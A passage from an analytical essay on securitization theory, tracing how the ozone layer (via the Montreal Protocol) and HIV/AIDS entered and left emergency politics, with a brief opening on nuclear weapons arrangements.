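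Some of the more modest arrangements have outlasted the limits on weapons numbers. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that the hotlines between Moscow and Washington still worked and that agreements covering ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place, according to Kunitsyna's report for Russian state television, *Ryabkov Announces the Preservation of Elements of Strategic Stability with the US*. The two governments made those agreements in 1988 and 1989, and Ryabkov said Russia had no plans to dismantle them.

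## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Every country has since joined the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

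The danger from ozone depletion has begun to shrink, whereas nuclear warheads multiplied even as détente changed the politics of the Cold War. It is less clear that ozone left emergency politics, because it may never have been part of it.

### How a refrigerant destroys ozone

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they react with almost nothing. By the mid-1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. But because CFCs are stable, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process.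 One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules this way, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

The process runs much faster over Antarctica. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex forms each winter and traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone above the continent disappears within weeks.

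### From spray cans to a treaty

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, worked out the basic mechanism by which CFCs destroy ozone in 1974. They had only a prediction of ozone loss, not measurements, but they took it to journalists and politicians and urged people to stop buying CFC sprays. Many people in North America and Scandinavia did. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits this boycott with putting replacement products on the shelves before any government acted.

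The US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate threats to ozone without waiting for scientific certainty. In 1978 the agency banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark took similar steps. World emissions of ozone-depleting substances, which had been growing steadily, stayed roughly level from 1975 to 1984.

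The issue then faded. The ban had removed the use that most consumers knew about, and Ronald Reagan's first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, was hostile to regulation in general. The European Community, now the leading producer, was reluctant to limit an export business. Militello points out in *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) that European law also required scientific certainty before a ban, while American law did not. When the UN Environment Programme asked governments in 1980 and 1981 to set targets and stop adding capacity, the Community ignored the request.

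The Vienna Convention of March 1985 reflected this stalemate. It committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. In May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s, a decline unlike anything anyone had predicted.

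Formal talks on limits began in December 1986. The American delegation proposed a freeze followed by cuts of 20%, 50% and eventually 90%. European negotiators wanted little more than a freeze. Reagan's cabinet was also divided. In May 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sun cream, an idea that was widely ridiculed. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA in June. The treaty signed in September required a freeze followed by a 50% cut.

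### What the Antarctic hole contributed

Sources disagree about how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. In the popular account, scientists found the hole, the public became alarmed, and governments acted. IISD gives roughly this account, including rumours of blind sheep in the far south, and says the discovery spurred governments to go beyond the Vienna Convention. Andersen and colleagues also present the Protocol as a response to the hole. But Militello says the discovery had a negligible effect on the negotiations, and Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, said much the same in his memoir.

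The dates support the sceptics. Two months before Farman's paper appeared, the Vienna conference resolved to work towards a protocol on CFCs by 1987. The United States had banned CFC sprays seven years before the paper, though IISD lists that ban among the responses to the hole. While delegates negotiated the protocol, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, the solar cycle or a change in the winds had caused the hole. Instruments on aircraft flying from southern Chile in August and September 1987 measured low ozone where reactive chlorine was high, but the scientists did not announce this until two weeks after the signing. The negotiators had agreed to leave Antarctica out of their calculations because their models could not explain the hole.

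The ozone hole may still have influenced the talks, because ministers and company directors read about it in the newspapers. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it changed the mood of the talks and made caution easier to defend, even though delegates kept it out of the formal discussion. That seems likely but is hard to prove. The hole's effect on the second round, in London in 1990, is much clearer. By then governments knew that chlorine had caused the hole, and they agreed to eliminate CFCs altogether.

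### Whether ozone was ever in emergency politics

Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how great powers respond to threats to humanity, counted ozone among the few successful macrosecuritizations. Campaigners and scientists warned of harm to life across the planet, and governments accepted the warning and acted. Brian Gareau, writing for E-International Relations, cites research suggesting that without the treaty the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere would have lost half their ozone by 2050, and the Southern Hemisphere 70%. Andersen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that policymakers had faced an "existential risk", but the Protocol's own preamble refers to "precautionary measures" and to taking "technical and economic considerations" into account. Governments would have had no reason to weigh the cost if they had put survival before everything else.

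A better test is to look for the exceptional measures, and there are a few candidates.

- **Acting before proof.** Governments limited a profitable product on the strength of a theory and some models. But American law had allowed this since 1977, and Congress had passed that law in the usual way.
- **Banning things people relied on.** Refrigeration and electronics depended on CFCs, and in 1987 many uses had no ready replacement. The treaty gave companies years of notice, however, and stopped at a cut of half.
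- **Punishing outsiders.** The parties agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. This was harsh, though the 1973 convention on endangered species had already put conditions on trade with non-members.
- **Binding governments in advance.** A large enough majority of the parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, with no new ratification. Few treaties go this far, and it is the strongest of the four candidates.

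Governments dealt with ozone depletion through ordinary political procedures, without ruling by decree, suspending laws or keeping the science secret. American officials estimated that the savings from fewer skin cancers would far exceed the costs of controls. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. The response was also slower than it can seem, because the nine months of formal talks began twelve years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

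Militello describes familiar regulatory politics, though he does not use the Copenhagen School's terms. In his reading, American officials were exporting a standard that their own companies already had to meet, despite objections from colleagues who disliked regulation and international bodies. Ozone might still pass Floyd's test, since governments changed their behaviour and cited the threat as the reason. But it was probably never in emergency politics under the stricter definition, which requires exceptional measures. It looks more like riskification, since there was no enemy and the response was precautionary.

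If governments never adopted exceptional measures to protect the ozone layer, the case is weak evidence about how such measures end. It is much better evidence that people can describe a danger to the whole planet, and be believed, without governments adopting such measures.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

The treaty groups CFC-12, which was the gas in most refrigerators and car air conditioners, with four other CFCs and caps each country's total consumption of the group. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. CFC-12 has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country could use more of one gas if it used less of another, so governments and companies could decide which uses to give up first.

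For a rich country that consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of these CFCs in 1986, the 1987 text set annual limits of 100,000 tonnes from July 1989, 80,000 from July 1993 and 50,000 from July 1998, with no further cuts planned. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to lower the final limit to zero in 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the phase-out forward to January 1996 and set a limit of 25,000 tonnes from 1994. The country therefore had to stop consuming these CFCs two and a half years before the original treaty would have required it to halve its consumption.

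Developing countries with low consumption per head had longer. They froze their use in 1999 at its average level for 1995 to 1997, cut it by half in 2005 and by 85% in 2007, and stopped in 2010.

The parties made these changes to CFC-12 through adjustments. An adjustment alters the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party six months after formal notification. It needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others, though in practice the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At the London meeting, the parties adjusted the CFC limits and amended the treaty to cover carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two common solvents.

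The adjustment procedure takes some decisions away from national parliaments, which is a drawback if normal politics means that people can contest a policy at home. But those parliaments had approved the procedure when they ratified the treaty, and a government that objects can withdraw on a year's notice. The procedure also let the parties act on new scientific findings without having to present each one as a crisis.

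### Trade, money and exemptions

A treaty among some of the world's CFC users might have achieved little if factories had moved to countries that hadn't joined. The Protocol therefore barred its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later from importing products that contained them. Militello notes that it also discouraged parties from exporting CFC technology to non-parties or financing CFC plants there, but exempted technology that would reduce emissions. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers.

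China and India objected that rich countries had caused the problem and now wanted poorer ones to pay for expensive substitutes. Governments meeting in London responded by creating the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory. Developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's 14-member executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

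Three expert panels advise the parties on the science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs, but the parties can reject their recommendations. A government can request an exemption to keep using a banned chemical where health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no workable alternative exists. The technology panel reviews the request and the parties decide. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which some countries made with CFCs for nearly two decades after 1996. This let patients keep their medicine and removed what might have been the best argument against the treaty.

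### DuPont and the search for substitutes

DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it said it would stop if reliable evidence showed they were harmful, and it began looking for substitutes. It largely gave up the search around 1980, because the alternatives cost more and no law required anyone to buy them. In 1980 the industry set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against regulation, and the group grew to about 500 companies.

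In 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits. Militello attributes the change partly to bad publicity and partly to the prospect of a treaty milder than the American law already in force. The latest international scientific assessment had also made outright denial difficult.

DuPont still resisted a complete ban in early March 1988, when its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify one. Within weeks a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production. It closed its last CFC plant in 1999, according to IISD.

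There is reason to doubt cynics' suggestion that DuPont backed the treaty because it expected to make more money from patented substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and its refusal in March 1988 is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan, though it probably did see an advantage over less prepared rivals. American officials gave a more convincing account of how regulation and substitutes were connected. Before the Montreal talks, they argued that companies would not resume research unless they expected the CFC market to shrink sharply, and that early substitutes would discourage other countries from building plants for an outdated product. So the limits came first and created demand for the substitutes. Some of these turned out to be cheap, as electronics firms found when they cleaned many circuit boards with water-based products or skipped the cleaning.

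Some substitutes for CFCs created a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. They contain no chlorine and barely affect ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs, using an ozone treaty to address a climate problem without having to create a new institution.

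### Strawberries and methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, apart from "critical uses" with no feasible alternative and the treatment of goods in quarantine. American strawberry growers said the alternatives would ruin them. In 2003 the US government warned that its leading role in the treaty might suffer without exemptions. In an essay for E-International Relations, Gareau describes the threat as a new chapter for the Protocol, in which the country that had pushed hardest for the treaty put its own industry's data ahead of the international experts' judgement.

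The United States got permission to use about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, or 37% of its 1991 level. Environmentalists sued the EPA for allowing more than the decisions of the treaty's parties seemed to permit. They lost in 2006, when a federal appeals court held that those decisions were political commitments and did not bind the agency under American law.

Gareau, writing in about 2013, feared that profit had displaced precaution in the treaty's politics. But the exemptions shrank, and American growers' critical-use exemptions ended after 2016. The delay harmed the ozone layer and probably some farm workers. Still, the parties settled their dispute over money and evidence by bargaining over tonnages, and no government left the treaty.

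### The return of CFC-11

A more alarming failure emerged in May 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the concentration in the air of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. It should have been falling at a steady or increasing rate, because no country still admitted to making the gas. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

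The pattern of CFC-11 leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not explain such a rise. The team found that the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown, which meant that the new gas was coming from the north. At the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 tended to coincide with the arrival of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. That summer investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies said they were using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

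In 2019 a second team traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, had recorded pulses of CFC-11 for years, and the team ran weather models backwards to work out where the air had come from. The Chinese government, which had questioned the scale of the problem, stepped up inspections and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

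The treaty's reporting system had missed these emissions because it relies on what governments declare. Scientists detected them with instruments that happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world have no such stations. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, now also exceed what governments report.

### Recovery and the current agenda

The commonly used recovery dates for the ozone layer come from the 2022 assessment by the treaty's scientific panel. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives them as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. Recovery means a return to 1980 levels, before the hole appeared. The panel has since issued the executive summary of its next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according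 to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Recovery may be delayed because the treaty exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. At that rate, recovery in the middle latitudes would come about seven years late, around 2073. This date is much later than 2040 because the study tracks the chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere, which take longer to return to 1980 levels than ozone does.

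The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and its average area of 25 million square kilometres was more than twice the area of the United States. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and a NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

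NOAA published those measurements on 4 November 2026, while the treaty's parties were holding their annual meeting in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat reports that delegates negotiated into the early hours of Saturday before agreeing on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over. They failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, and postponed the trade question until next year. To save money, they will try shortening one of their 2027 meetings from five days to four.

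## AIDS as emergency, security threat and ordinary disease

Politicians have twice presented AIDS as an emergency. In the 1980s they debated whether to confine or exclude people with HIV, and some governments did so. Governments never used exceptional measures of this kind to protect the ozone layer. Around 2000, diplomats warned that the epidemic could bring down armies and states, and their warnings led mostly to funding.

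HIV has killed more than 40 million people. It spreads through sex and blood and from mother to child, but not through casual contact, and it can take ten years to cause illness. The body never clears it, so a quarantine for HIV would have no natural end, unlike one for cholera, which ends within weeks, when patients recover or die.

### Sanatoria, quarantine and the US entry ban

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, mostly among young gay men, and nobody knew the cause until 1983. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* (Smith and Whiteside, 2010) describes a public response of blame and fear, in which preachers called the disease divine punishment. In 1986 the columnist William F. Buckley proposed tattooing people with AIDS to warn their sexual partners and anyone sharing a needle with them.

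That November, Californians voted on Proposition 64, which would have put AIDS on the list of diseases for which officials could isolate people. The political extremist Lyndon LaRouche backed it, and 71% of voters rejected it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the proposition was a securitizing move that its audience turned down.

In 1986 Cuba's government, without seeking public consent, began testing most adults for HIV and sending those who tested positive to sanatoria. The armed forces ran the first one, outside Havana, and many early residents were soldiers who had served in Africa. Residents kept their salaries and received good food and medical care, but they could leave only for short visits, at first with an escort. Around 1993 the government began letting people go home after a period of assessment and education, though some chose to stay.

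Cuba's infection rate stayed far below that of most of the Caribbean, and defenders of the sanatoria credit them for this. But Cuba also traced sexual contacts thoroughly, received few foreign visitors and had very little injecting drug use, so it is hard to say how much the confinement contributed.

The United States never quarantined its own citizens on this scale, but in 1987 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to bar foreigners with HIV, although the virus was already widespread in the country. Federal health officials tried to drop the ban in 1991. Congress responded in 1993 by writing it into immigration law, so that officials could no longer lift it.

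The ban also led to detention without trial. From late 1991 the American government held more than 200 Haitian refugees with HIV at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Most had shown a credible case for asylum, but the ban kept them out of the United States. A federal judge ordered their release in June 1993, two days before President Bill Clinton signed the law that made the ban harder to remove. Congress repealed that provision in 2008, and the ban ended in January 2010, more than 13 years after effective treatment became available.

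### Exceptional in the opposite direction

Gay activists and many health officials also wanted special rules for AIDS, but ones that protected patients more than usual. American doctors routinely tested people for syphilis and reported cases by name to health departments, which traced the patients' partners. For HIV, many states required written consent and counselling before a test, and offered anonymous testing. In 1991 the public health scholar Ronald Bayer called this approach "HIV exceptionalism".

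The argument for the rights-based approach was partly practical. The people most at risk already faced discrimination, and officials feared that compulsion would drive them away from clinics. Smith and Whiteside report that new infections in the United States fell from about 130,000 in 1984 to about 60,000 in 1991, and they give this approach some of the credit. Its effect is hard to establish, because many gay men had changed their behaviour before most of these policies existed. But the general epidemic that people feared never arrived in the West, which suggests that mass quarantine was unnecessary there.

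This episode complicates the usual account of securitization, because campaigners claimed that a danger was unlike any other in order to tighten the limits on what a state may do.

The special protections weakened once treatment arrived in 1996. Early diagnosis now clearly helped patients, so obstacles to testing became harder to defend. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine testing unless a patient declined, and by 2008 every state collected the names of people diagnosed with HIV. AIDS was becoming an ordinary disease in American clinics while the entry ban was still in force.

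### How AIDS reached the Security Council

Most people with HIV lived in Africa, and these arguments had done very little for them. According to Smith and Whiteside, developing countries received only 6% of the world's spending on HIV prevention in 1990 and 1991. UNAIDS, the joint UN programme set up in 1996 to coordinate work on the epidemic, published its first comprehensive figures in 1998 and began pressing for more money.

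Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, took the issue to the Security Council. On 10 January 2000, Vice-President Al Gore presided over the Council's first meeting on AIDS and said the disease threatened the institutions that hold a society together. The same month, the US National Intelligence Council published an estimate of the global threat from infectious disease, with figures suggesting that 40 to 60% of soldiers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had HIV.

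People who saw AIDS as a security threat argued that armies would lose officers and trained soldiers, and that governments would lose teachers, police and civil servants faster than they could replace them. They argued that peacekeepers would carry the virus into and out of war zones. They also warned that millions of orphans would grow up without support and become easy recruits for armed groups. Tony Barnett and Alan Whiteside suggested in a textbook that some of these orphans might seek salvation "with assistance from a Kalashnikov or a bomb".

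The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308* (2000) in July 2000. *Resolution 1308* warned in its preamble that the AIDS epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council's requests in the numbered paragraphs were much more modest and dealt almost entirely with peacekeepers. It encouraged governments to offer them education, treatment and "voluntary and confidential" testing. The Council thus followed the rights-based approach of the 1980s even in a security resolution.

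The US government provided the most money. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), with $15 billion over five years, and Congress approved it in May. In 2008 Congress authorised up to $48 billion for another five years, including money for tuberculosis and malaria. By the early 2020s PEPFAR had spent more than $100 billion, and the State Department credited it with saving about 25 million lives.

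PEPFAR was an emergency plan in name, but Congress debated it, attached conditions and voted each year on its funding. Bush also presented it to Congress as a "work of mercy", so the security argument was at most one of several reasons for it.

### Who accepted the security claim

Scholars often cite Resolution 1308 as the moment AIDS became a security issue. Rushton (2009), in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, doubts that the Security Council's members were persuaded. The Russian and Chinese representatives did not speak at either session of the January meeting. France was also reluctant at first, and many of the countries that supplied peacekeepers apparently opposed the resolution.

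Rushton also obtained British diplomatic telegrams under freedom of information law. Four days before the vote, the Foreign Office told its mission in New York that the text did not obviously fall within the Council's competence, but that the mission should keep supporting the Americans. Two days before the vote, the draft still ended with the Council deciding to remain "actively seized of the matter", the standard phrase for keeping an issue on its agenda. In the final text, the Council only expressed "keen interest in additional discussion". Vetoing a resolution about a human catastrophe would have looked terrible, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence that everyone agreed.

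Later events support Rushton. Peacekeeping missions gained AIDS advisers, condoms and testing, but the Council took no emergency measures. It held further meetings on AIDS in 2001, 2003 and 2005, and then stopped. Nobody mentioned the epidemic at the Council's high-level meeting on peace and security in Africa in September 2007.

Colin McInnes and Rushton later concluded that some audiences had accepted the claim more than others. The American government largely accepted it. UNAIDS used it alongside arguments about development and human rights, and the UN General Assembly made little use of it at its 2001 special session on AIDS.

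Some governments saw AIDS as a security threat long before the Council did. In 1986 Fidel Castro told Uganda's new president, Yoweri Museveni, that 18 of the 60 Ugandan officers sent to Cuba for training had HIV. Museveni, who had just won power in a civil war and depended on his army, made prevention a national campaign. Feldbaum's thesis *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus* counts Uganda and Thailand as early cases in which treating AIDS as a security threat clearly helped. The Council's later claim made much less difference in Thailand, where activists and people living with HIV by then shaped much of the response and preferred to talk about rights.

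### Elbe's dilemma

In 2006 the political scientist Stefan Elbe asked whether anyone should describe AIDS as a security threat, even if doing so worked. The case in favour is that health ministers often have little influence, and describing a disease as a threat to national survival gets the attention of presidents and finance ministries. In poor countries where AIDS was killing huge numbers of people, more money and political attention could save many lives.

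Elbe also saw two dangers in describing AIDS as a security threat. The first is that security language shifts work from doctors and community groups towards armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV.

The second danger comes from thinking in terms of threat and defence. Rich countries that give money to protect themselves may stop when they no longer feel threatened. Governments may give soldiers and officials treatment first because those people keep the state running. If governments portray AIDS as an overwhelming threat, the public may come to see infected people as dangerous, after activists spent years trying to persuade employers and neighbours otherwise.

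In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider a possible solution, reserving the security label for pathogens that spread rapidly. This would limit the occasions for suspending people's rights. But it would also exclude HIV, and they see advantages in applying the label to HIV in poor countries. Elbe concludes that securitization theory cannot settle whether to treat AIDS as a security threat, but that people who know the dangers of doing so can try to reduce them.

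Later events gave some support to both sides of the dilemma. Funding for AIDS grew enormously, though it is unclear how much security arguments contributed. Nobody used Resolution 1308 to justify new sanatoria, but some armies did exclude people with HIV. In 2008 a South African court struck down a military policy that barred them from recruitment, promotion and foreign deployment.

### Cheap drugs and the missing collapse

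Treatment did the most to turn AIDS into an ordinary disease. HIV mutates quickly and soon becomes resistant to a single drug. From 1996 doctors combined three drugs, which suppress the virus so well that it rarely becomes resistant. A person who starts early and keeps taking the drugs can expect a nearly normal lifespan. Later studies showed that people whose treatment suppresses the virus do not pass it on through sex, so treating patients also protects others.

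At first only rich countries could afford this treatment. Smith and Whiteside put the price at more than $25,000 per patient per year originally, about $10,000 by 2000 and less than $100 by 2010. Much of the fall came from competition. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Activists in South Africa and the United States attacked the patent rules that kept cheap copies out of poor countries.

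Emergency language helped here too. Trade rules let governments license copies of patented drugs, and in a national emergency they could do so without first negotiating with the patent holder. In Doha in November 2001, members of the World Trade Organization agreed that each government could decide what counted as an emergency, and named HIV as a possible example. Zimbabwe declared a six-month emergency over HIV in 2002 to obtain cheaper drugs, and later extended it to the end of 2008. This emergency power limited the rights of patent holders without restricting patients' freedom.

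While drugs made the disease less frightening, the evidence for the security argument was weakening. UNAIDS commissioned a report from Barnett, co-author of the Kalashnikov passage, and Gwyn Prins to give the Council a firmer factual basis. Their 2005 report, Rushton recounts, was scathing. They found that writers had copied statistics about infected armies from one another until "soft opinions" had "hardened into facts". Rushton thinks the report contributed directly to AIDS dropping off the Council's agenda. Whiteside, the textbook's other author, wrote with Smith in 2010 that little evidence linked HIV prevalence to security problems.

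The worst-affected states did not collapse because of AIDS. Botswana remained a stable democracy even though more than a fifth of its adults had HIV, and in 2002 it began the first programme in sub-Saharan Africa to offer treatment to everyone who needed it. Zimbabwe's economy did collapse, but land seizures and hyperinflation explain the collapse much better than AIDS does.

The warnings may have prevented the disaster they described. This is plausible for peacekeepers, since many armies introduced education and testing after 2000. It is less convincing for whole states, because the predicted breakdown had not happened by the end of 2003, when millions had already died and only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment.

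### From Resolution 1308 to Resolution 1983

The UN Security Council returned to AIDS in June 2011, and the record of its *6547th meeting* (2011) shows how far opinion had moved. India's representative said that the epidemic had not caused the instability members had feared in 2000, and that the heaviest burdens fell on societies with no connection to conflict. Russia's representative said that AIDS did not cause conflicts but that conflicts helped it spread. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, recalled the fear that peacekeepers would spread the virus and said this had not happened, partly because of good military health policies.

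UNAIDS's director, Michel Sidibé, also called the risk to peace "far more nuanced than we thought in 2000". Only France described the threat as greater than before. Its foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that AIDS was a threat to international peace and security "today more than ever".

All 15 members then supported Resolution 1983. The UN press release *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention* (2011) still described the Council as reaffirming its commitment to address AIDS as a threat to peace. In practice, the resolution encouraged peacekeeping missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that people had once viewed troops mainly as a risk to civilians and now saw them as part of prevention and care. The number of peacekeepers seeking voluntary counselling and testing had risen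 from fewer than 2,000 to more than 14,000 in five years.

No one had to declare that AIDS was no longer a security threat, because India could deny that it had ever been one and France could insist that it still was while both voted for the same training programmes.

### What happened to the money

Special treatment for AIDS attracted critics as soon as it worked. In 2007 and 2008 the health consultant Roger England argued in the *British Medical Journal* that HIV caused 3.7% of deaths but received 25% of international health aid. He said that separate AIDS programmes took staff away from public clinics and spending decisions away from governments. But other researchers found that AIDS money had improved access to other kinds of care. Smith and Whiteside report that by 2009 Britain had moved some of its AIDS funds to maternal health and health systems, and the Netherlands had cut its AIDS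 funding by $70 million.

These shifts are fairly direct evidence that an issue can lose resources when it leaves emergency politics. Donors decided AIDS was one health problem among many and funded it accordingly, while more than half the people who needed treatment still lacked it. But a minister trying to prevent deaths from malaria or childbirth could reasonably have welcomed the change.

A much larger shock came in January 2025, when President Donald Trump paused almost all foreign aid. The United States had been providing nearly three-quarters of donor governments' spending on HIV. Within days, clinics received orders to stop work, though a waiver issued at the start of February let some treatment resume. In a modelling study in *The Lancet HIV*, Debra ten Brink and colleagues estimated that cuts announced by five donors could cause between 4.4 and 10.8 million extra infections by 2030,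 and up to 2.9 million extra deaths. UNAIDS estimated 4 million extra deaths by 2029 if PEPFAR's services disappeared altogether.

The worst of these projections has not come true so far. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that 32.1 million of the 40 million people with HIV were on treatment in November 2026, compared with UNAIDS's earlier figure of 31.6 million for the end of 2024. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that infections and deaths are still declining, despite turmoil caused by funding cuts. But low- and middle-income countries are $4.3 billion short of what they need, and prevention has suffered most. People who become infected because they miss out on prevention now will appear in the figures only after they take a test.

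The exit from emergency politics does not explain all of this. The pause covered almost every kind of foreign aid, including programmes never called a security matter, and PEPFAR had kept its funding for nearly two decades after the Council lost interest. Elbe's warning about self-interest is still relevant, because PEPFAR's separate clinics, staff and supply chains depended on a foreign government, which in 2025 redefined what it owed to anyone else.

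The cuts also threatened UNAIDS. The UN Secretary-General proposed closing it by the end of 2026 as part of wider savings, but its board refused (Cullinan, 2026, *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*). The vote on 26 October was unanimous, and the board agreed to streamline the programme while keeping its mandate (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*). In November, Southern African health ministers warned that disruptive reform could still jeopardise the goal of ending AIDS as a public health threat by 2030 (UNAIDS, 2026).

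UNAIDS does work that is compatible with normal politics, even if a sceptic could see the board's decision as lock-in, with a body created for a crisis outliving it. It collects figures, coordinates agencies and argues for money, and it has no power to detain or exclude anyone. *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), which it published in July, uses alarming language to support an ordinary budget request.

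### Criminal laws on HIV

Lock-in is easier to find in criminal law. American states began passing HIV-specific offences in 1986, and in 1990 Congress made some AIDS funding conditional on states being able to prosecute people who knowingly exposed others to HIV. More than a dozen African countries passed similar laws after 2004, many of them based on a model law drafted with American aid money. Dozens of countries still have such laws.

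Many criminal laws on HIV punish people for not disclosing their infection, even if they could not have transmitted it. In 2009 an Iowa court sentenced Nick Rhoades to 25 years in prison after a single sexual encounter. He had used a condom, his treatment had suppressed the virus, and his partner did not become infected. The court later suspended the sentence, but he had to register as a sex offender. Iowa changed its law in 2014, and the state's Supreme Court threw out his conviction a few weeks later.

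Legislatures added these offences to their criminal codes by ordinary votes, so there was no emergency proclamation to revoke. Repeal requires each legislature to reopen the subject, and few politicians gain from doing so. Illinois repealed its law in 2021 and Maryland in 2025, but most American states still have one.

### Which of Hansen's forms fits

Rearticulation best fits the history of AIDS treatment. Activists shifted the question from how to protect society from infected people to who should get medicine and at what price. Governments, companies and patients could bargain over that, and cheap drugs then removed much of the original fear. Replacement fits less well. Terrorism came to dominate the security agenda after September 2001, but the Security Council kept discussing AIDS until 2005, and the largest sums for fighting it came after 2003.

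Some people were also silenced. In the 1990s the sense of emergency faded in the West while the African epidemic was growing, and the people dying there had little say in the decision to stop treating AIDS as an emergency. More recently, the groups most at risk have been the easiest to leave out. When the American government allowed some HIV services to resume in February 2025, it permitted preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women, so gay men, sex workers and people who inject drugs lost their American-funded supply.

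## Nuclear weapons and the exceptional measures that stayed

Most of the special rules that governments made for nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s are still in force, whereas most of those made for AIDS weakened once treatment arrived. In the United States, knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is secret by default, the president can order their use without anyone else's approval, and crews stand ready to launch some of them within minutes. Arms treaties changed the number of weapons but did not change these measures.

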